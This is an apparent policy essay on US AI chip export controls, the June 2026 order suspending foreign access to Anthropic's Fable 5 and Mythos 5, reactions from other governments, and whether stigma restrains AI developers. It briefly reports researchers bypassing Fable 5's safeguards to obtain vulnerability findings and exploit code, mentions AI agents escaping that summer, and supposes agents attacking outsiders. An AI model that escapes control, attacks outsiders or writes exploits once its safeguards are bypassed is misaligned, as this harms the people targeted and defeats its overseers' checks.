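American officials have tried several ways of deciding which foreigners to trust. The Biden administration's AI diffusion framework offered access to countries and companies "willing to abide by certain safety and security mitigations" (Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*). The Trump administration dropped it two days before most of it was due to apply (Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, *BIS to Rescind Rule on Export Controls for AI Chips*).

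The administration then loosened its limits on chip sales to China. In December 2025 Trump said that Nvidia could sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese customers if the US government got 25% of the money. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put the change into effect the next month. Officials would now consider applications to sell certain chips to China case by case instead of presuming refusal. According to the text in the Federal Register, a seller could ship China at most half as many of a given chip as it shipped to American users.

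Washington does not seem to treat China as simply outside the circle of trusted states. Officials called Chinese AI a danger, then let China buy some of the hardware to build it in return for a share of the proceeds. China bought little. In November Bessent reported a "paucity of orders" for the H200, which he attributed to China's effort to develop its own chips. If he is right, China turned down the chips because it wants to be independent of foreign suppliers, and its refusal is not a sign of restraint.

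#### Eighteen days in June

On June 12, 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to its two strongest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for every foreign national. The order covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to the company's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it turned both models off for everyone. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent the order.

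The order followed a report by Amazon researchers who had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code that exploited one. According to The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Redeploys Claude Fable 5 & Mythos 5*, Anthropic replied that much weaker models, including Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, could find the same flaws. If so, anyone could still find them with a Chinese model, even though the order kept a Canadian hospital from using an American one.

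The government first let about 100 American organizations resume using Mythos. On June 30 it lifted the controls on both models, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day, though Anthropic was still working with officials on which foreign partners could have Mythos. Protests from abroad played no visible part in the decision to lift the controls. Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026) reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told the company he was lifting the ban on Fable because it had agreed to look for security risks and deal with them.

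The order fits none of the three views well. It cut off access for people who were not American citizens, so it treated a British researcher in San Francisco the same way as a hacker in Pyongyang, even though Britain has met every proposed standard for a "civilized" state. A defender of special responsibilities could say that the United States was containing a danger it had created. But the United States consulted nobody whose access it cut off, and Anthropic says the letter did not give details of the security concern.

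#### Renting chips from abroad

The November rule closes a gap in the chip controls. A Chinese company that cannot buy Nvidia's best chips can rent them in a foreign data center, for example in Malaysia. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, estimates that such rentals could supply a quarter of China's AI computing power by the end of 2026 (Singh, *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips*).

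Suppliers now need a license to send advanced chips to any data center in the world that they know will provide more than a set amount of computing power to a company based in China or another restricted country. The threshold is about 750 of Nvidia's H100 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Under the assumptions Scher and colleagues used for their draft treaty, 750 H100s would reach its training ceiling of 10^24 FLOP in a little over two weeks. The rule therefore restricts Chinese renters, but not American companies at home, starting at about the scale where a ban on superintelligence might start to restrict everyone.

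The restricted countries are Macau and those under American arms embargoes, which puts China in the same category as Iran, North Korea, Haiti and the Central African Republic (Katten, *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips*, 2026). The rule took effect on the day Trump met Xi in Shenzhen and called him "my friend."

A separate rule now requires a license for most shipments of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, because American officials think chips sent there are especially likely to end up in China. But according to The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), a company headquartered in the United States is exempt if it reports its shipments every month. An American cloud company in Kuala Lumpur can therefore import chips more easily than a Malaysian university can.

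In CNA's *US chip export curbs test Southeast Asia’s AI ambitions*, Matthias Hendrichs, who advises AI companies in Singapore, says the rule will affect anyone who wants to own chips, including research institutes and national AI projects, while firms that rent from an American provider will notice it less. The rule may have been written only to stop smuggling, but it also makes depending on American companies more attractive.

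### What other governments did

The governments on the November list mostly cooperated. Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, said the next day that his government could help American officials check how companies there use their chips, according to Head Topics' *US Tightens AI Chip Exports to Singapore and Malaysia*. In 2025 figures, Singapore accounted for 22% of Nvidia's reported revenue but used only about 1% of the chips, because most chips sold through Singapore are shipped directly to other countries. Wong had little reason to risk Singapore's own supply to defend that trade. Malaysia's trade minister told data center operators to comply and said they would have to disclose their chip imports and power use.

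A treaty banning superintelligence would need inspections much like these. Southeast Asian governments have accepted them from the United States without a treaty or any right to inspect American data centers in return. They are cooperating because they need the chips, so their cooperation is little evidence of whether they think the arrangement is fair. Indonesia and Brazil had also joined China's WAICO four months earlier, which at least gives them another supplier to approach.

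India's government has been building its own AI capacity through the IndiaAI Mission, which has assembled more than 34,000 AI chips for startups and universities to share and has commissioned a dozen Indian models, according to The Indian Express' *Don’t bet on an AI trickle-down*. But India imports the chips, so its sovereign AI program can still depend on American export licenses.

Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, has proposed that middle powers act together. He told the World Economic Forum in January 2026 that Canada was working on AI with like-minded democracies so that it would not have to choose between dominant states and giant computing companies. His aim was to avoid dependence, and he did not propose stopping anyone from building superintelligence.

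### What the critics object to

The harshest criticism has come from commentators. Saxena and Singh, the Indian researchers who revived the phrase "nuclear apartheid," note in The New Indian Express that the people asking most loudly for restraint built their own AI without it. They see the June order as an "effective veto" over what the rest of the world may use. They also complain that Amodei relies on companies' voluntary measures to address mass job losses, the danger that matters most to many poorer countries.

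*From Atoms for Peace to AI for Allies* (Ahmad, 2026), an essay in a Pakistani newspaper, compares American offers of "sovereign" AI that runs on American chips to President Dwight Eisenhower's offer to share civilian nuclear technology under American oversight. Pakistan later faced decades of sanctions over its nuclear program, and Zeeshan Ahmad concludes that America had only lent its expertise and could withdraw it. In Ahmad's view, the AI offers repeat that bargain.

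These writers stigmatize the powerful, as the third view predicts, but for restricting access to the technology. Supporters of the TPNW said that nobody should have nuclear weapons, whereas people who object to technological apartheid want access, and the natural remedy is more chips and models for the countries that lack them. A campaign against superintelligence could therefore win these critics' approval by attacking American companies, then lose it by asking India to stop as well.

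Ajay Kumar (2026), formerly India's top defense official, comes closer to the campaigners in *Ahimsa against extinction*, which he wrote in a personal capacity. He worries about both superintelligence itself and two countries controlling it. He suggests a duty for everyone, including India. India would write rules that become stricter as a system's abilities grow, whatever people use it for. Countries outside the American and Chinese camps would share information and help verify that developers follow common safeguards.

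The Indian Express article, by a writer at the Observer Research Foundation, argues that India should seek binding guarantees of access to chips and models, and closer ties to Europe and other middle powers. The writer warns that each American restriction makes cheap Chinese open models more appealing, so India could face rationing by the United States while China courts it. A downloaded model does offer some independence, since neither government can switch it off. Washington may try to restrict such models too, and Chinese developers told Nikkei Asia they were worried about a ban on their open models.

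A coalition of middle powers could do more than disapprove if it included the Netherlands and South Korea. The Dutch company ASML is the only one that sells the machines needed to make the most advanced chips, and South Korean companies produce most of the high-speed memory that AI chips use. Withholding these would hurt the United States as well as China. So far, however, the Netherlands has used its position mainly to restrict China, at the urging of the United States. The Netherlands and South Korea also rely on the United States for their defense, so a threat to cut off American developers would be dangerous for them and not very believable.

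### Has stigma moved either power?

In a poll of 2,000 American adults that the Future of Life Institute published in October 2025, 64% said that nobody should develop superhuman AI, either ever or until it is proven safe and controllable. Only 5% favored fast development without regulation. The institute campaigns for a ban, so other pollsters might word the questions differently, but the margin is large.

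The Chinese public seems to view AI much more favorably than the American public does. In a 2024 Ipsos survey, 83% of Chinese respondents thought that AI products had more benefits than drawbacks, compared with 39% of Americans. The question was about the products people use now, though, and someone can like a chatbot and still fear superintelligence. The Chinese sample was also more urban and educated than the country as a whole. Still, nothing suggests that public disgust is putting political pressure on Xi.

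Trump's tone changed. In September he refused to put on brakes. In November, after his party had lost ground in the midterm elections, he said that he and Xi both wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes." Public opinion and the escapes of AI agents that summer may have contributed to the change. But he added the condition that regulation must not "destroy trillions of dollars of value," and he continued to oppose international rules. He was still weighing safety against economic cost, whereas a taboo is supposed to put some acts beyond that kind of calculation.

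A few American politicians and executives now talk as if superintelligence were forbidden. On November 22 Meta's Alexandr Wang published an essay warning against a "handover" of society to AI. Representative Yassamin Ansari, a Democrat, shared it and called on Congress to pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence. Meta is still competing to build superintelligence, and Ansari does not speak for her party. A norm would begin with statements like these, but most ideas that begin this way never become norms.

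#### What employees can do

Developers depend on a small number of skilled people, who could refuse to do work they found shameful. In 2018 thousands of Google employees signed a letter against Project Maven, a Pentagon contract to analyze drone footage with AI. Google let the contract lapse and promised not to build AI for weapons. This comes close to passing the test for restraint, since Google gave up business it had wanted, largely because its staff thought the work was wrong.

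Google dropped the promise in February 2025. Two of its executives explained that there was now a global competition for leadership in AI and that democracies should win it. The shame had been strong enough to affect one company while the stakes were modest, but the same work became respectable again once executives could describe it as a patriotic duty.

Later protests have asked for less or have come from people who were leaving. In June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter demanding the right to warn the public about risks without retaliation, but they did not ask the companies to stop. Jacob Coxon, who worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, has since accused them of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence," as Kumar reports. Employees in China would risk much more by publishing such a letter, so this kind of pressure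 is likely to fall mostly on American companies.

#### Why developers hold back

Developers sometimes delay a release voluntarily. In July 2025 OpenAI postponed its first open-weight language model in years to run more safety tests, and Sam Altman pointed out that nobody could take the weights back once they were out. The company published them in August. In spring 2026 Anthropic withheld Mythos from the public because hackers might exploit it, and gave selected organizations access to strengthen their defenses. By June it had built Fable 5 to give everyone else Mythos's abilities.

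The companies gave something up in making these decisions, and their stated reasons may well be sincere. But those reasons concern what criminals might do with a model, and a company that ignored them could face lawsuits, angry customers and new regulation. Withholding a model from the public can also be profitable if banks and governments will pay for early access. A developer that halts training because its agents have attacked outsiders is mainly containing a security failure, and it would probably do the same if nobody disapproved of superintelligence.

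The delays also came after the developers had trained the models, so they are not evidence that the developers were reluctant to build them. No one has shown that OpenAI or Anthropic held back, as Google did over Maven, because its staff or the public found the work shameful. The June shutdown was carried out to comply with an order.
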